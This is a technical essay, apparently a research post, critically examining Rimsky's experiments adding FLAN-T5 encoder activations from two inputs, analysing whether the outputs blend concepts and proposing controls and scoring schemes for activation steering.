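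It is less clear whether rescaling helps in practice. Aparin and Gaintseva compared plain addition with addition followed by rescaling, both three quarters of the way through a model, and got very similar results. However, their steering strengths were moderate compared with Rimsky's. At the highest setting, the steered vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.7 with the steering direction. If a vector starts at a right angle to that direction, adding enough to reach 0.7 makes it about 1.4 times longer, whereas Rimsky's 10x makes the stream roughly ten times longer. The comparison is therefore more relevant to her 1x runs than to her 10x runs.

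Rotating the activation instead of adding a vector to it avoids the extra length. Vu and Nguyen observe that adding a vector before a normalization has the same effect as rotating the activation toward that vector by less than 180 degrees. For two vectors of equal length at a right angle, Rimsky's scale factors correspond to rotations of about 6, 45, 56, 84 and 89 degrees. Vu and Nguyen let the user choose the angle instead of a coefficient, because a coefficient that works at one layer can be far too large or too small at another.

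For Rimsky's purposes, rotating the poetry vector toward the broken-leg vector would give better control over the mixture, but it wouldn't create a new kind of mixture. At any one position, the rotation passes through the same directions as adding increasing amounts of the broken-leg vector. Evenly spaced angles would cover the gaps in her grid, and a given angle would mean the same thing at each block.

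Keeping the length fixed can also do harm. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated every activation to a chosen cosine similarity with a concept direction and then varied only its length. At a similarity of 0.7, making the vectors 20% longer than the originals cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, where perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Scores for the intended effect, such as more positive or less toxic text, changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. They also trained linear probes to detect the concepts. Probes given only directions did about as well as probes given the full activations, while probes given only lengths did little better than chance.

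Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer vector has more capacity to hold both the concept and everything else the model needs at that token. The derivation above points to a simpler possible explanation. In a model that normalizes the stream before every step, making all the vectors 20% longer only reduces later updates to 83% of their usual size relative to the stream. Perhaps the later layers respond badly to a strongly rotated vector, and shrinking their updates limits the damage. If so, the extra length from Rimsky's additions may sometimes have helped keep the answers fluent. Repeating her runs at block 9 with the original length restored would test this.

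## What FLAN-T5 wrote

At 10x and 100x, the mixing input determines nearly everything in the answer. The runs at 0.1x, 1x and 1.5x are better evidence on whether concepts combine, because the base input keeps at least 40% of the weight in each (if the two texts' vectors are equally long). *Activation adding experiments with FLAN-T5* includes outputs at 0.1x and 1x for all twelve pairs, but at 1.5x for only four. Nearly all of the 0.1x outputs repeat the base answer.

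### Seven more pairs about feelings

Besides the poetry competition and the broken leg, Rimsky published seven pairs for the feelings model, all with the vectors added after block 11 of 12. The table gives the feelings from each input's unmodified answer in brackets after the input, and omits opening phrases such as "The person would likely feel". The last column shows whether the content of the 1x answer fits the base input, the mixing input or both. These are judgments, and another reader might well classify a row or two differently.

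| Base input | Mixing input | Answer at 1x | Answer at 1.5x | Content at 1x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning a prestigious chess tournament (elated, proud, motivated) | Breaking an arm while skateboarding (pain, shock, disappointment) | disappointment, pride, and "a sense of loss for the loss of a significant event" | not published | both |
| Scaling Everest alone (accomplishment, pride) | Falling while trampolining (shock, disappointment, frustration) | fear, excitement, and accomplishment "for achieving a goal" | fear, frustration, and "a sense of being part of something larger" | both |
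| Winning a prestigious poetry competition (elated, proud, motivated) | Perfecting a chocolate eclair recipe ("satisfied" three times) | elated, proud, and "satisfied with their achievement" | not published | both |
| Creating a cool painting (accomplishment, satisfaction, joy) | Tripping over an object while jogging (frustration, pain, annoyance) | accomplishment, satisfaction, and accomplishment again "for achieving a desired outcome" | not published | base |
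| Creating a cool painting (as above) | Falling off a horse (frustrated, disappointed, frustrated) | accomplishment, satisfaction, and "joy in capturing the moment" | excitement, frustration, and accomplishment "for achieving a desired outcome" | base |
| Learning clowning in a fun circus group (excited, excited, eager) | Playing chess in a serious chess club (belonging, connection, excitement) | camaraderie, excitement, belonging, and "the joy of playing in a group" | belonging, excitement, and camaraderie in "a lively and engaging game of chess" | both |
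| Learning clowning in a fun circus group (as above) | Winning a chess tournament (elated, proud, motivated) | accomplishment, pride, and joy "for achieving a goal in the sport" | not published | mixing |

The chess win with the broken arm is the closest parallel to the poetry and broken-leg example. "Disappointment" is in the mixing answer, and "pride" corresponds to "proud" in the base answer. The ending fits neither input alone. It could describe a player who misses an important tournament because of an injury, which would be a real blend, or it could be an accident of wording. The unmodified model wrote "a sense of loss for the broken leg" in Rimsky's main example, so "a sense of loss for the" may be a stock phrase for injuries. "Significant" is in the base answer. That phrase and that word make up most of the ending, so it need not refer to a missed tournament.

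The 1x answer for Everest also reads like a blend of a great climb and a bad fall, but it would make sense as a reply to the base question. The words "fear" and "excitement" are in neither unmodified answer, and climbing Everest alone is frightening in itself. At 1.5x, the answer includes "frustration", which is in the trampoline answer, and replaces accomplishment with a feeling of being part of something larger, which is odd for someone climbing alone.

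With the poetry prize and the eclair recipe, the model's output is almost a splice of the base and mixing answers. "Elated, proud" comes from the base answer, "satisfied with their" comes from the mixing answer, and only "achievement" is new. The result is smooth, but both inputs describe a success, so this pair is a much easier test of combining concepts than a victory and an injury.

In the openings that the table omits, the phrase "a mix of" introduces the chess and Everest answers at 1x, and the Everest and horse-fall answers at 1.5x. The phrase probably came from the accidents, because the unmodified model also used it for the skateboarding, jogging and trampolining accidents, and for none of the pleasant situations. It is therefore not good evidence that the model was describing two situations at once.

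### The painting and the clowns

The painting answers show no sign of either accident at 1x, but the additions did change the ending from "a beautiful and unique piece of artwork" to a desired outcome or a captured moment. Rimsky also tried the horse fall at 1.5x, and that answer includes both frustration and accomplishment, so the two situations can appear together. Unequal vector lengths would explain why they did so only at the higher scale. If the painting's vectors were one and a half times as long as the horse fall's, an even mixture would need a scale factor of 1.5. Rimsky did not publish a 1.5x run for the jogging accident, so its 1x answer isn't good evidence that the painting and the accident can't mix.

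The clowning pairs are the only ones where adding at 0.1x visibly changed the answer. The base answer is about being "eager to explore the joy of clowning". With either chess input added at 0.1x, the answer begins "A sense of joy, excitement, and excitement", followed by performing in a supportive environment in one case and a chance to show one's talent in the other. Neither continuation mentions chess, and both suit a circus. As with the two endings for a chess victory, the unmodified model may have given the new opening almost as high a probability as the original one. The shared opening could also come from the influence of chess, since both added inputs involve it, although nothing in the wording points to that.

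At 1x, the chess club blends with the circus rather well. The mixing answer contains "belonging", the base answer contains "joy", and "playing in a group" combines a word from the chess question with a word from the circus question. At 1.5x, chess dominates. The only possible trace of the circus is "lively", a strange word for a club that the input describes as serious. The tournament win already dominates at 1x, where only "joy" could have come from the clowns.

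Almost none of the 1x answers about feelings include details specific to either situation. They refer to goals, outcomes, achievements and an unspecified group instead of the artwork, the clowning and the injuries. Perhaps neither input's details are likely enough at equal weights to be chosen over a general phrase that fits many situations. This vagueness makes the answers easier to read as blends, since "achieving a goal" fits almost any situation.

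### Recipes as sets of ingredients

The recipe answers need less interpretation because one can treat each list as a set and look up where every item comes from. The table does this for the four answers at 1x. Repeated items count once, "tomato" and "tomatoes" count as the same item, and near matches such as onion and onion powder count as different items.

| Pair and place | In the base answer only | In the mixing answer only | In both | In neither |
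|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacos + chicken pie, 4/8 | 4: tortillas, lettuce, tomato, sour cream | 3: chicken, salt, pepper | 0 | 2: onion, garlic |
| Tacos + chicken pie, 8/8 | 3: tortillas, lettuce, tomato | 5: chicken, paprika, salt, pepper, vegetable oil | 0 | 3: onion, garlic, cumin |
| Spinach pasta + beef burritos, 8/8 | 0 | 2: ground beef, onion | 2: salt, pepper | 5: garlic, tomato sauce, cheddar, sour cream, guacamole |
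| Ham sandwich + cheese sandwich, 8/8 | 0 | 0 | 7: bread, lettuce, tomato, mayonnaise, mustard, salt, pepper | 0 |

Of the 36 items, 7 appear only in the base answer, 10 only in the mixing answer, 9 in both and 10 in neither. A looser count would reduce the 10 in neither to 4, because the chicken pie has garlic powder and onion powder, the burritos have tomato, and both the pasta and the burritos have some kind of cheese. Cumin, guacamole, and the garlic and sour cream in the pasta and burrito answer are new by either count.

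Tacos and chicken pie have no ingredients in common, and the answers at both places contain some of each. The result is a sensible recipe for chicken tacos, but the pie contributes less than the count suggests, because salt and pepper go into almost any dish and neither answer at 1x includes anything that makes it a pie, such as the flour and butter. At 4/8, the only distinctive ingredient from the pie is the chicken. Neither list includes all 17 ingredients of the two dishes, but the longest list that Rimsky published has 12, so the model would probably have stopped well before 17 anyway.

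When the beef burritos' activations are added to the spinach pasta's, the answer lists no pasta, no spinach and none of the three Italian cheeses in the base answer. It has no tortillas either. The pasta arguably left a trace, because the ground beef, onion, garlic and tomato sauce could start a meat sauce, but the list continues with cheddar, sour cream and guacamole. Together the ingredients would make a decent taco filling, so the mixing input clearly dominates. Guacamole fits the burritos but is in neither unmodified answer, so the decoder did not simply read two ingredient lists out of the mixed vectors and merge them.

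Three of the four lists also repeat an ingredient, which none of the six unmodified lists does. Tomato appears twice in each taco answer, and sour cream twice in the burrito answer. This may be a small sign that the decoder has trouble with the mixed vectors. Repetition isn't evidence of this in the feelings task, because the unmodified model's answer for an eclair was "satisfied, satisfied, and satisfied".

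All four answers at 1x begin with the first item of the mixing answer: chicken for both taco runs, then ground beef, then bread. If the two inputs had equal influence, about half the answers would be expected to begin with the base answer's first item. With only three different pairs, this could easily be chance, but longer mixing vectors would also produce this pattern.

### The sandwich without ham or cheese

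When the activations for a ham sandwich recipe and a cheese sandwich recipe were added together, FLAN-T5 wrote the seven ingredients that the recipes share and left out both ham and cheese. A person asked to combine the two would make a ham and cheese sandwich, so this result seems at first to count against the idea that adding activations adds concepts.

This result is less damaging than it looks, because if the vectors combine linearly, adding two very similar inputs should favour what they share. As with the shared opening question, adding at 1x doubles the shared part. If s is the shared part, p the ham and q the cheese, the ham sandwich's vector is s + p and the sum is 2s + p + q. As an invented example, if s has length 2, p and q each have length 1, and all three are at right angles, the ham makes up 1/√5 of the length of the ham sandwich's own vector, or about 45%. In the sum it makes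 up 1/√18, or about 24%. The final normalization fixes the overall length, so the decoder receives the ham at roughly half its usual strength and the shared part at slightly more than usual.

The order of the lists may also help explain why the output includes neither ham nor cheese. The ham sandwich's list begins with ham, bread and lettuce, and the cheese sandwich's begins with bread and then cheese. The decoder writes from left to right, so ham was likely only at the start, where the decoder wrote "bread". Cheese was likely only after that, where the decoder wrote "lettuce". The rest of the two lists is the same, with no other natural place for ham or cheese. If this explanation is right, the encoder's vectors could have contained both ingredients, each slightly less probable than the word the decoder wrote instead. The probabilities of "ham" and "cheese" at those two points would show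 whether that happened, but Rimsky published only the text.

Zhang, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Semantic Control in Discrete Latent Spaces with Transformer Quantized Variational Autoencoders*, got a similar mixture from another model based on T5. They trained it to reproduce its input sentence, and between the encoder and the decoder they replaced each token's vector with the nearest of 10,000 learned vectors. They then added the vectors of two sentences, one about animals that tend to have the same colour as their environment and one about animals that need respiration to survive. The model wrote that animals are likely to survive in their environment. "Animals" is in both sentences, "are likely to" and "their environment" are in the first, and "to survive" is in the second. Zhang and colleagues present this as a success, but the output leaves out colour and respiration,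 which were the points of the two sentences. They, too, support the claim about adding vectors with examples and give no success rate.

### Why a sum can become a union or an overlap

*Set-Theoretic Compositionality of Sentence Embeddings* (Bansal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) provides useful terms for these outcomes. It studies embeddings that represent a whole sentence with a single vector, and defines set-like operations on pairs of sentences. If one sentence is "Emma walked in the park and took photographs" and the other is "Emma walked in the park and admired the flowers", their overlap is that Emma walked in the park, and their union is one coherent sentence that includes the walk, the photographs and the flowers.

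Bansal and colleagues also proposed where a good encoder should place the vectors for these new sentences. The vectors for the two original sentences define a plane. The overlap sentence's vector, projected onto that plane, should fall between the two original vectors. The union's should too if the original vectors are about equally long, and otherwise it should lie near the longer one. They used these criteria to compare sixteen encoders, and some encoders may fail them.

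If an encoder meets both criteria, a point midway between two inputs fits their overlap and their union equally well. Any difference between the overlap and the union must lie outside the plane of the two input vectors. Rimsky's addition can't supply that difference, because the sum of two vectors lies in their plane. The additive picture therefore doesn't predict whether the model will write about a ham and cheese sandwich or a sandwich with neither. For additions at 8/8, where no encoder blocks remain, that depends on what the decoder does with an intermediate vector. The argument applies only loosely to Rimsky's encoder, which produces one vector per token rather than one per sentence.

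Bansal and colleagues built their test data from consecutive sentences in news articles because they thought set operations on unrelated sentences would be less revealing. Most of Rimsky's pairs are unrelated. For example, it is hard to say what a painting and a fall from a horse have in common, or what their union would be. The pair of sandwiches is the clearest exception, and it produced the only answer that exactly matches a set operation.

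### Rimsky's conclusion and the full table

Rimsky concluded that adding another input's activations at a wide range of points in the encoder can produce "intelligible and sensible outputs" that mix the concepts in both inputs. The outputs at 1x are intelligible, and even the oddest is a grammatical answer to the question or a plausible list of food.

Mixing is less consistent. Counting the poetry and broken-leg example, seven of the twelve answers at 1x contain something from both inputs, two keep to the base input, two mostly follow the mixing input, and one has only what the inputs share. The same procedure at the same scale can therefore produce some of the content from both inputs, exactly the content they share, or items that neither unmodified answer contains. Rimsky has enough good examples to support her claim that mixing is possible, but this table is not enough to show that adding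 activations generally yields the two concepts together.

One reader asked Rimsky how she would tell correct mixing from unrelated concepts placed side by side. She answered that in many cases the model seems to mix correctly "in some subjective sense", and that this is more visible in the feelings task, where it combines victory and injury into overcoming adversity. In another example from her reply, the base input was about a delicious banana cake and the mixing input, added after the last block at 1.5x, was about a hiking injury. The model wrote of pain, surprise and accomplishment "for overcoming the mistake". This blend is similar to the poetry and broken-leg answer, and it is better evidence of mixing than the Everest or eclair answers because the two situations evoke opposing feelings. Another reader was impressed by the combinations, called them non-superficial, and became more optimistic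 about the technique.

In *Activation adding experiments with llama-7b*, Rimsky wrote that concepts "continue to combine well" in a larger, decoder-only model. That post also relies on selected examples, and not all of them show concepts combining. When she added the activations from a list of French foods to "The capital of Germany is", with a multiplier of 17, the model continued with "Paris", which answers the question for France instead of combining France with Germany.

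Rimsky did not say how many pairs she tried with FLAN-T5 or how she chose the ones in the table, which she introduced as further examples of mixing behaviour. She included the painting and the sandwiches, so she can't have kept only the best results. But seven out of twelve can't be treated as a success rate, because the twelve rows have only nine different base inputs and we don't know how the unpublished runs turned out.

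Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues (2024) measured such a rate for pictures in *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation*. They used Stable Diffusion, which generates images from a text encoder's output. They drew 1,000 random pairs from a list of common nouns that are easy to picture, and took a weighted average of the encoder's final vectors for each pair, which is close to what Rimsky did after the last block. For each average, they generated ten images and used an automatic classifier to check which of the two things appeared.

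Matsuhira and colleagues counted a pair as blended if at least two of the ten images showed both things. At equal weights, 62% of pairs passed. When one noun had a weight of only 0.1, close to the mixing input's weight in Rimsky's 0.1x runs, 14% or 26% passed, depending on which noun had the lower weight. Under a looser standard, which also accepted separate images of each thing, 86% passed at equal weights. Some of the blended images showed the two things together, such as a calf in a cave, and others fused them, as in an armoured spider, so even the stricter count doesn't separate juxtaposition from a true blend. But it includes every pair they drew, and a random sample of Rimsky's situations and recipes would allow a comparable count for text.

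## Other explanations for a blended output, and how to test them

When a reader asked how to tell mixing from juxtaposition, Rimsky also suggested two ways to improve on her subjective judgement. One was to try the method on larger language models, to see how well it handles more complex combinations. The other was to have a more advanced model, such as GPT-4, score how well the concepts had combined.

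If GPT-4 gave full marks to the poetry and broken-leg answer, which describes triumph over a physical and mental challenge, that text would be a blend, but the summed vectors might not have contained one. The decoder may produce sensible text whatever it receives, or it may receive two separate messages and combine them itself. The addition may only average the next-word probabilities. Rimsky may also have published mostly the pairs that worked. Further runs could test each of these explanations, most with only small changes to her code.

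### A decoder trained on stock phrases

The gpt-3.5-turbo answers in Rimsky's finetuning data for the feelings task seem to follow a narrow pattern of two or three emotions and a reason. A decoder trained on these answers might produce plausible emotions in the same pattern even when the encoder's vectors make little sense, and a reader would then supply the connection between them.

Fluent text is weak evidence that a model's vectors are undamaged. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compared steering in base models and their instruction-tuned versions. In the base models, methods that introduced the intended concept also made the text much less fluent. The instruction-tuned models kept fluency scores close to the maximum of 2 but largely ignored the steering. FLAN-T5 is also instruction-tuned, yet Rimsky reports in *Activation adding experiments with FLAN-T5*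 that adding activations in the decoder often led to grammatical errors.

Stock phrases can't easily explain why the answer's content changes with the mixing input, such as why a broken leg adds pain to the answer and a chicken pie adds chicken. But stock phrases could explain the wording that joins the two inputs' content, and Rimsky's best example depends on such wording. An easy check is to search the finetuning data for "triumph" and count how often "overcoming" comes soon after it. If it usually does, the decoder could have produced the rest of the phrase from the first word alone.

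A stronger control adds random vectors in place of the broken leg's. The simplest version draws a random direction at each position and gives it the length of the vector it replaces. However, a random direction in 768 dimensions is almost at a right angle to the poetry vector, whereas two texts that share an opening question probably have fairly similar vectors. The random vector would then disturb the run more than the real one did. Rewriting the sum at 1x suggests a fairer version:

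h(base) + h(mix) = 2 · h(base) + d,  with d = h(mix) − h(base)

The fairer control keeps 2 · h(base) and replaces only d with a random vector of the same length. If the two real vectors are equally long and have a cosine similarity of 0.8, their sum points about 18 degrees away from the poetry vector. The fairer control would also point about 18 degrees away, while the simple control would point 45 degrees away. If the model still wrote about overcoming hardship under the fairer control, stock phrases would be the likely cause.

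Another useful control is to add real activations with the wrong content. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) include a similar control in SteerScope, the suite of tests for steering methods in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* They compute a steering vector in the usual way, as a difference between two groups of examples, but assign the examples to the groups at random. For Rimsky's experiment, one could add the activations for waiting at a bus stop. A judge who sees only the answer would then try to pick the mixing input from four candidates. Accuracy well above 25% would show that the content of the mixing input affects the answer, even if the phrasing is standard.

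### Two messages in one row of vectors

Cross-attention lets the decoder use different encoder positions for different words. After the addition, some positions may mainly represent the competition and others the leg, because one text's vector is longer there or the other text has no token there. The decoder could take "triumph" from one position and "pain" from another and combine them itself. Finetuning probably gave it some training in this, because the pottery example in the finetuning data has two events in one input, throwing pottery and losing track of time.

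One test is to add the vectors from the broken-leg sentence in random order, so that the vector at "leg" might be added to the one at "would". The last encoder block is the best place to do this, since there are no later encoder blocks for the shuffle to disrupt. If the blend depends on particular pairings, such as "leg" with "poetry", it should weaken. If it survives, that could be because every position holds a summary of its whole sentence, or because the decoder can extract information about both situations from any position.

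Leaving out the addition would help to separate these cases. The encoder would process each text alone, and the decoder would receive both sequences of final vectors, one after the other. With the simplified token count used earlier, that makes 13 + 12 = 25 vectors, each from only one text. If the answer is as well blended as Rimsky's, the decoder can combine the texts without summed vectors.

The opposite test keeps the sums but restricts cross-attention to one position. If the answer still combined triumph with pain, both would have to come from one summed vector, apart from anything the decoder tends to add regardless of its input. The decoder was not trained on single-vector inputs, so a replicator should first check that one position from an unmodified run is enough for a reasonable answer. If it isn't, the test can use a small group of positions instead.

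### Averaging probabilities instead of vectors

A blend can also arise without any change to the encoder. Suppose the model answers the poetry question and the broken-leg question in two parallel runs. At each step, a program averages the two sets of probabilities for the next word, picks the most probable word and appends it to both answers. With invented numbers, one step might look like this:

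| Next word | Poetry run | Broken-leg run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| joy | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| shock | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| surprise | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The poetry run alone would output "joy" and the broken-leg run alone would output "shock", but "surprise" ranks highest in their average. So a word that appears in neither unmodified answer doesn't have to come from a new concept in the hidden vectors. This could explain the "surprise" in Rimsky's main example, and perhaps the guacamole in her recipe for pasta and burritos.

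Averaging the two runs' output probabilities can also produce coherent endings, because both runs continue the same text. Once "pain" is in the answer, the poetry run has to continue a description of a prizewinner that starts with pain, and overcoming a challenge is a natural continuation. Averaged probabilities are therefore the most serious rival explanation, and a replicator should test them first.

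Researchers can test this by generating averaged answers for every pair, with a weight of α/(1 + α) on the mixing run, and comparing them with the answers from summed vectors. If people can't tell the two sets apart, Rimsky's outputs give no reason to prefer an explanation based on hidden concepts.

A finer test compares the probabilities of single words. A weighted average of two probabilities can't exceed the larger of them. If the summed vectors give "triumph" a probability of 0.5, while the separate runs give it 0.2 and 0.05 after the same preceding words, this kind of averaging can't explain the result. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, then rescaling the results to sum to one, can give a word a higher probability than either run does, because it favours words that are fairly likely in both. In the table, it would give "surprise" a probability of 1. A replicator should therefore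 try both kinds of average.

### Naming both situations in the prompt

Rimsky could also have asked the unmodified model how someone would feel in the situation "Winning a poetry competition and breaking a leg". The answer would show how the model responds when both events are in one prompt. If it only listed emotions, while the summed vectors produced triumph over hardship, then adding the vectors would have an effect that combining the events in a prompt does not.

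The joint prompt also allows a comparison that doesn't involve the decoder. All three inputs begin with the same question, so their vectors line up over that opening. After subtracting the average activation at each position, one could measure whether the sum of the two separate runs points in nearly the same direction as the joint prompt's vectors. Without the subtraction, the shared question would make almost everything look similar. If the sum were closer to the vectors for its own joint prompt than to those for other pairs of situations, that would be fairly direct evidence for Rimsky's claim.

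Xie gives a good example of a plain-text control. Adding the average difference in activations between prompts with and without a request for JSON, a data format, made Gemma 2 produce JSON in 97.56% of cases. All the steered outputs began with "fastjson", so the vector might merely have supplied that word. Xie tested this by appending "fastjson" to the prompt, which worked less well than the vector, so the vector seems to have contained more than the word. A steering vector from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, succeeded in only 43.9% of cases, compared with 67.07% for appending "JSON" to the prompt.

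### Random pairs and blind scoring

The choice of examples can produce an impressive table even if no one intends to mislead. Rimsky could vary the two inputs, the block and the scale factor. If each answer has a 10% chance of reading like a blend by accident, someone who tries ten settings has a 65% chance of seeing at least one such answer.

A replicator could avoid this by choosing the block and scale factor beforehand, drawing pairs at random from a fixed list, and publishing every answer, much as Matsuhira and colleagues did with pairs of nouns for image generation. With 100 pairs, the margin of error on the success rate would be at most about ten percentage points. The control answers should be mixed in with the others, so that raters don't know whether an answer came from a sum of activations, an average of probabilities or a joint prompt.

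Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) used a design that would suit this purpose in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. Their 23 raters scored 296 answers from four steering methods and an unsteered model, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each answer. No rater saw two answers to the same instruction. A preregistered rule excluded any rater who failed either of two test items with obvious scores.

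### How benchmarks score steering

Rimsky's suggestion of a model as judge has since become common practice. Many papers on steering use AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025 with 500 concepts to steer toward. A language model scores each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept (C), whether it relates to the instruction (I) and whether it is fluent (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

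3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), or 0 if any of the three is 0

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. One with 2, 2 and 0 gets 0, so a method can't make up for ruined text by mentioning the concept more often.

On this scale, Xenos and colleagues measured 0.17 for Gemma 2 9B without steering and 0.48 with contrastive activation addition, the method from Rimsky's later paper. Their own method, which filters unrelated variation out of the steering vector, scored 0.84, and a plain instruction to focus on the concept scored 1.03. Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods on two sizes of Gemma 2 and added measures of knowledge, mathematics, social bias and safety. No activation method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without causing more side effects. These results are a good reason to include the joint prompt among Rimsky's controls.

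The ranking of the activation methods is less settled. Sparse autoencoders did poorly in the original AxBench study. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used supervision to select and label the features, and this brought the autoencoders close to LoRA, a common form of lightweight finetuning. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) objects that AxBench takes its concepts from descriptions of sparse autoencoder features rather than from explicit definitions of behaviour. Rimsky's experiment largely avoids this problem because the text of the mixing input already describes what she is adding.

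Later papers have adjusted the scoring. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) rewrites the judge's instructions to apply to complete responses, and tells the judge not to lower the fluency score when the length limit cuts a response off mid-sentence. It also uses each concept's best score across all steering strengths, which would be too generous for a test of Rimsky's claim. *Steerable by Design* (2026) uses gpt-5.6-luna as the judge and reports the concept score separately, treating losses in fluency and instruction-following as drawbacks of steering.

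Model judges do well on coarse distinctions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) had a model label answers as normal, related to the target concept, or corrupted, and its labels matched human ones 94% of the time. Finer scores are less reliable. Xenos and colleagues found that the rank correlation between human and model scores was 0.548 for both concept and instruction, but only 0.194 for fluency. People gave 77% of the 296 answers the top fluency score, while the model gave 59% of them a score of 1. People also disagreed with one another, giving exactly the same concept score only 54.8% of the time.

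Even so, people and the model ranked the five sets of answers in the same order, because errors on individual answers partly average out. A model judge could therefore compare Rimsky's sums with the controls over a hundred pairs, but its rating of the poetry and broken-leg answer alone would not be much more reliable than a careful reader's.

### Scoring a blend of two inputs

Even with a perfect judge, AxBench's scores would not settle the reader's question. Suppose the poetry question is the instruction and the injury is the concept. An answer such as "elated, proud and in pain" could get the top score of 2 on all three measures, although it only lists the emotions. The description of the top concept score does mention "more natural integration", but Xenos and colleagues had to explain to their raters that this refers to how the concept fits into the sentences, not whether it suits the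 instruction. Without this explanation, raters marked answers down for the out-of-place material that steering is meant to insert.

A benchmark for blends would need a separate score for each input's content and another for the connection between them. The scales could look like this:

| Measure | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base content | absent | vague enough to fit many situations | clearly present |
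| Mixing content | absent | vague enough to fit many situations | clearly present |
| Connection | one content is missing, or the two conflict | the answer lists both | the answer includes something that depends on both |
| Fluency | unreadable or repetitive | noticeable errors | natural |

For recipes, a connection score of 2 could mean that the ingredients make one plausible dish. Each score should come from a separate request to the judge, as in Xenos and colleagues' use of AxBench, so that one rating can't influence another. The judge of the mixing content, for instance, should see the answer and the mixing input but not the base input. Only the judge of the connection needs both inputs. Seeing both may make it more likely to report a link that isn't there, but this would also raise the controls' scores, so the comparison would still be fair.

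It would be better to report the connection score separately, because combining the scores into one number would hide whether an answer connects the two contents. An answer that clearly presents both contents but only lists them would score 2, 2, 1 and 2, with a harmonic mean of 1.6. An answer that connects them well but only vaguely hints at the poetry competition would score 1, 2, 2 and 2, which has the same harmonic mean.

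Another option is a forced-choice test. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) gave a steered model questions with four possible answers: one that fit two concepts, two that each fit only one of them, and one that was neutral. In one test, steering toward what the two concepts share raised the probability of the answer that fit both from 0.26 to 0.32, but the model didn't choose that answer more often. In Rimsky's case, a judge could read FLAN-T5's answer and decide whether the input was about the competition, the broken leg, both or neither. This would be easier than judging whether the answer connects the two, but an answer that only listed them would still pass.

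Few existing results can be compared with such scores. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) note in *From Weights to Activations* that researchers rarely measure directly whether several adaptations of a model combine without harming one another. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) found that simple steering vectors combine well if trained gates adjust their strength to the context, and that this preserved more of the model's general knowledge than adding them at constant strength. But a language and a style of behaviour need not be reconciled to appear in the same answer, whereas a prize and a broken leg call for an answer that relates the two.

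## Where to add: early blocks, late blocks and the decoder

A reader of *Activation adding experiments with FLAN-T5* asked Rimsky how she had chosen the block. She replied that she had tried a few places in the encoder and that the model's answers depended on the place. Her anecdotal impression was that adding at later blocks merged the concepts better, while adding at earlier blocks was more likely to produce "strange juxtapositions".

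### Banana cake and tacos at two depths

Her example used the banana cake and the hiking injury as inputs. Given only the cake, the model wrote about accomplishment, satisfaction and happiness. The table shows what it wrote when she added the injury's activations either near the start of the encoder or at its end.

| Scale factor | Added after block 1/12 | Added after block 12/12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | pain, disappointment, and disappointment "due to the unexpected injury" | pain, surprise, and a sense of accomplishment "for overcoming the mistake" |
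| 10x | pain, annoyance, and a sense of self-doubt | pain, shock, and a sense of loss "due to the unexpected injury" |

After block 12, the 1.5x answer keeps "accomplishment" from the cake and connects it to something that went wrong. After block 1, it keeps nothing from the cake and is an ordinary answer to a question about an injury. That is a worse mixture, as Rimsky thought, but it isn't a juxtaposition. Her reply gives no example of the strange juxtapositions she had in mind.

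The difference may also come from the relative weight of the two texts rather than depth itself. If the injury's vectors are longer than the cake's after block 1 but not after block 12, the same 1.5x scale factor gives the injury more weight at the early block. A smaller factor there might have made the cake reappear, but Rimsky reported no run below 1.5x for this pair.

She also published results for adding the tacos and the chicken pie together at two places in the small model, 4/8 and 8/8. At 1x, both answers begin with the same seven items: chicken, tortillas, lettuce, tomato, onion, garlic and tomato again. The 4/8 list continues with sour cream, salt and pepper, and the 8/8 list with cumin, paprika, salt, pepper and vegetable oil. Neither list is stranger than the other, but the earlier addition keeps slightly more of the tacos.

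The small model seems to have a stock list for Mexican food, which could explain this agreement even if depth matters. In another answer in Rimsky's table, where she added the beef burritos to the spinach pasta at 10x, the model wrote "ground beef", then ten items that match the 8/8 taco answer in the same order, including the repeated tomato, and then "olive oil". The two answers differ only in the meat and the oil, though they came from quite different sums. If the model does have a stock list, it needs little more from the encoder than "Mexican" and "chicken" to write the chicken taco recipe, so the pair is a poor test of where to add.

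The other pairs in her table each appear at only one place, usually 11/12 or 8/8. A fair comparison would run many pairs at every block and at several scale factors, so that a difference in vector length is not mistaken for an effect of depth.

### What a position holds early and late

Depth is still likely to matter, because information from the rest of the sentence reaches each position gradually. The vector at "banana" has been through only one attention step after block 1, so it probably still represents mostly the word itself, but after block 12 it may represent much of the situation the sentence describes.

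Suppose again that each word is one token and that the starts of the two texts line up. The cake and the injury then share positions like this:

| Base token | Baking | a | really | delicious | banana | cake | end marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing token | Falling | over | and | injuring | yourself | while | hiking |

Adding after block 1 therefore gives the encoder something close to "banana" plus "yourself", and the remaining eleven blocks have to work with that.

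The attention steps make this harder. To decide how much position i should draw on position j, a block multiplies a query vector, computed at i, by a key vector, computed at j. Let each position hold a sum a + b, where a comes from the cake and b from the injury. Leaving out normalization and T5's position term, the score is

(q(aᵢ) + q(bᵢ)) · (k(aⱼ) + k(bⱼ)) = q(aᵢ)·k(aⱼ) + q(bᵢ)·k(bⱼ) + q(aᵢ)·k(bⱼ) + q(bᵢ)·k(aⱼ)

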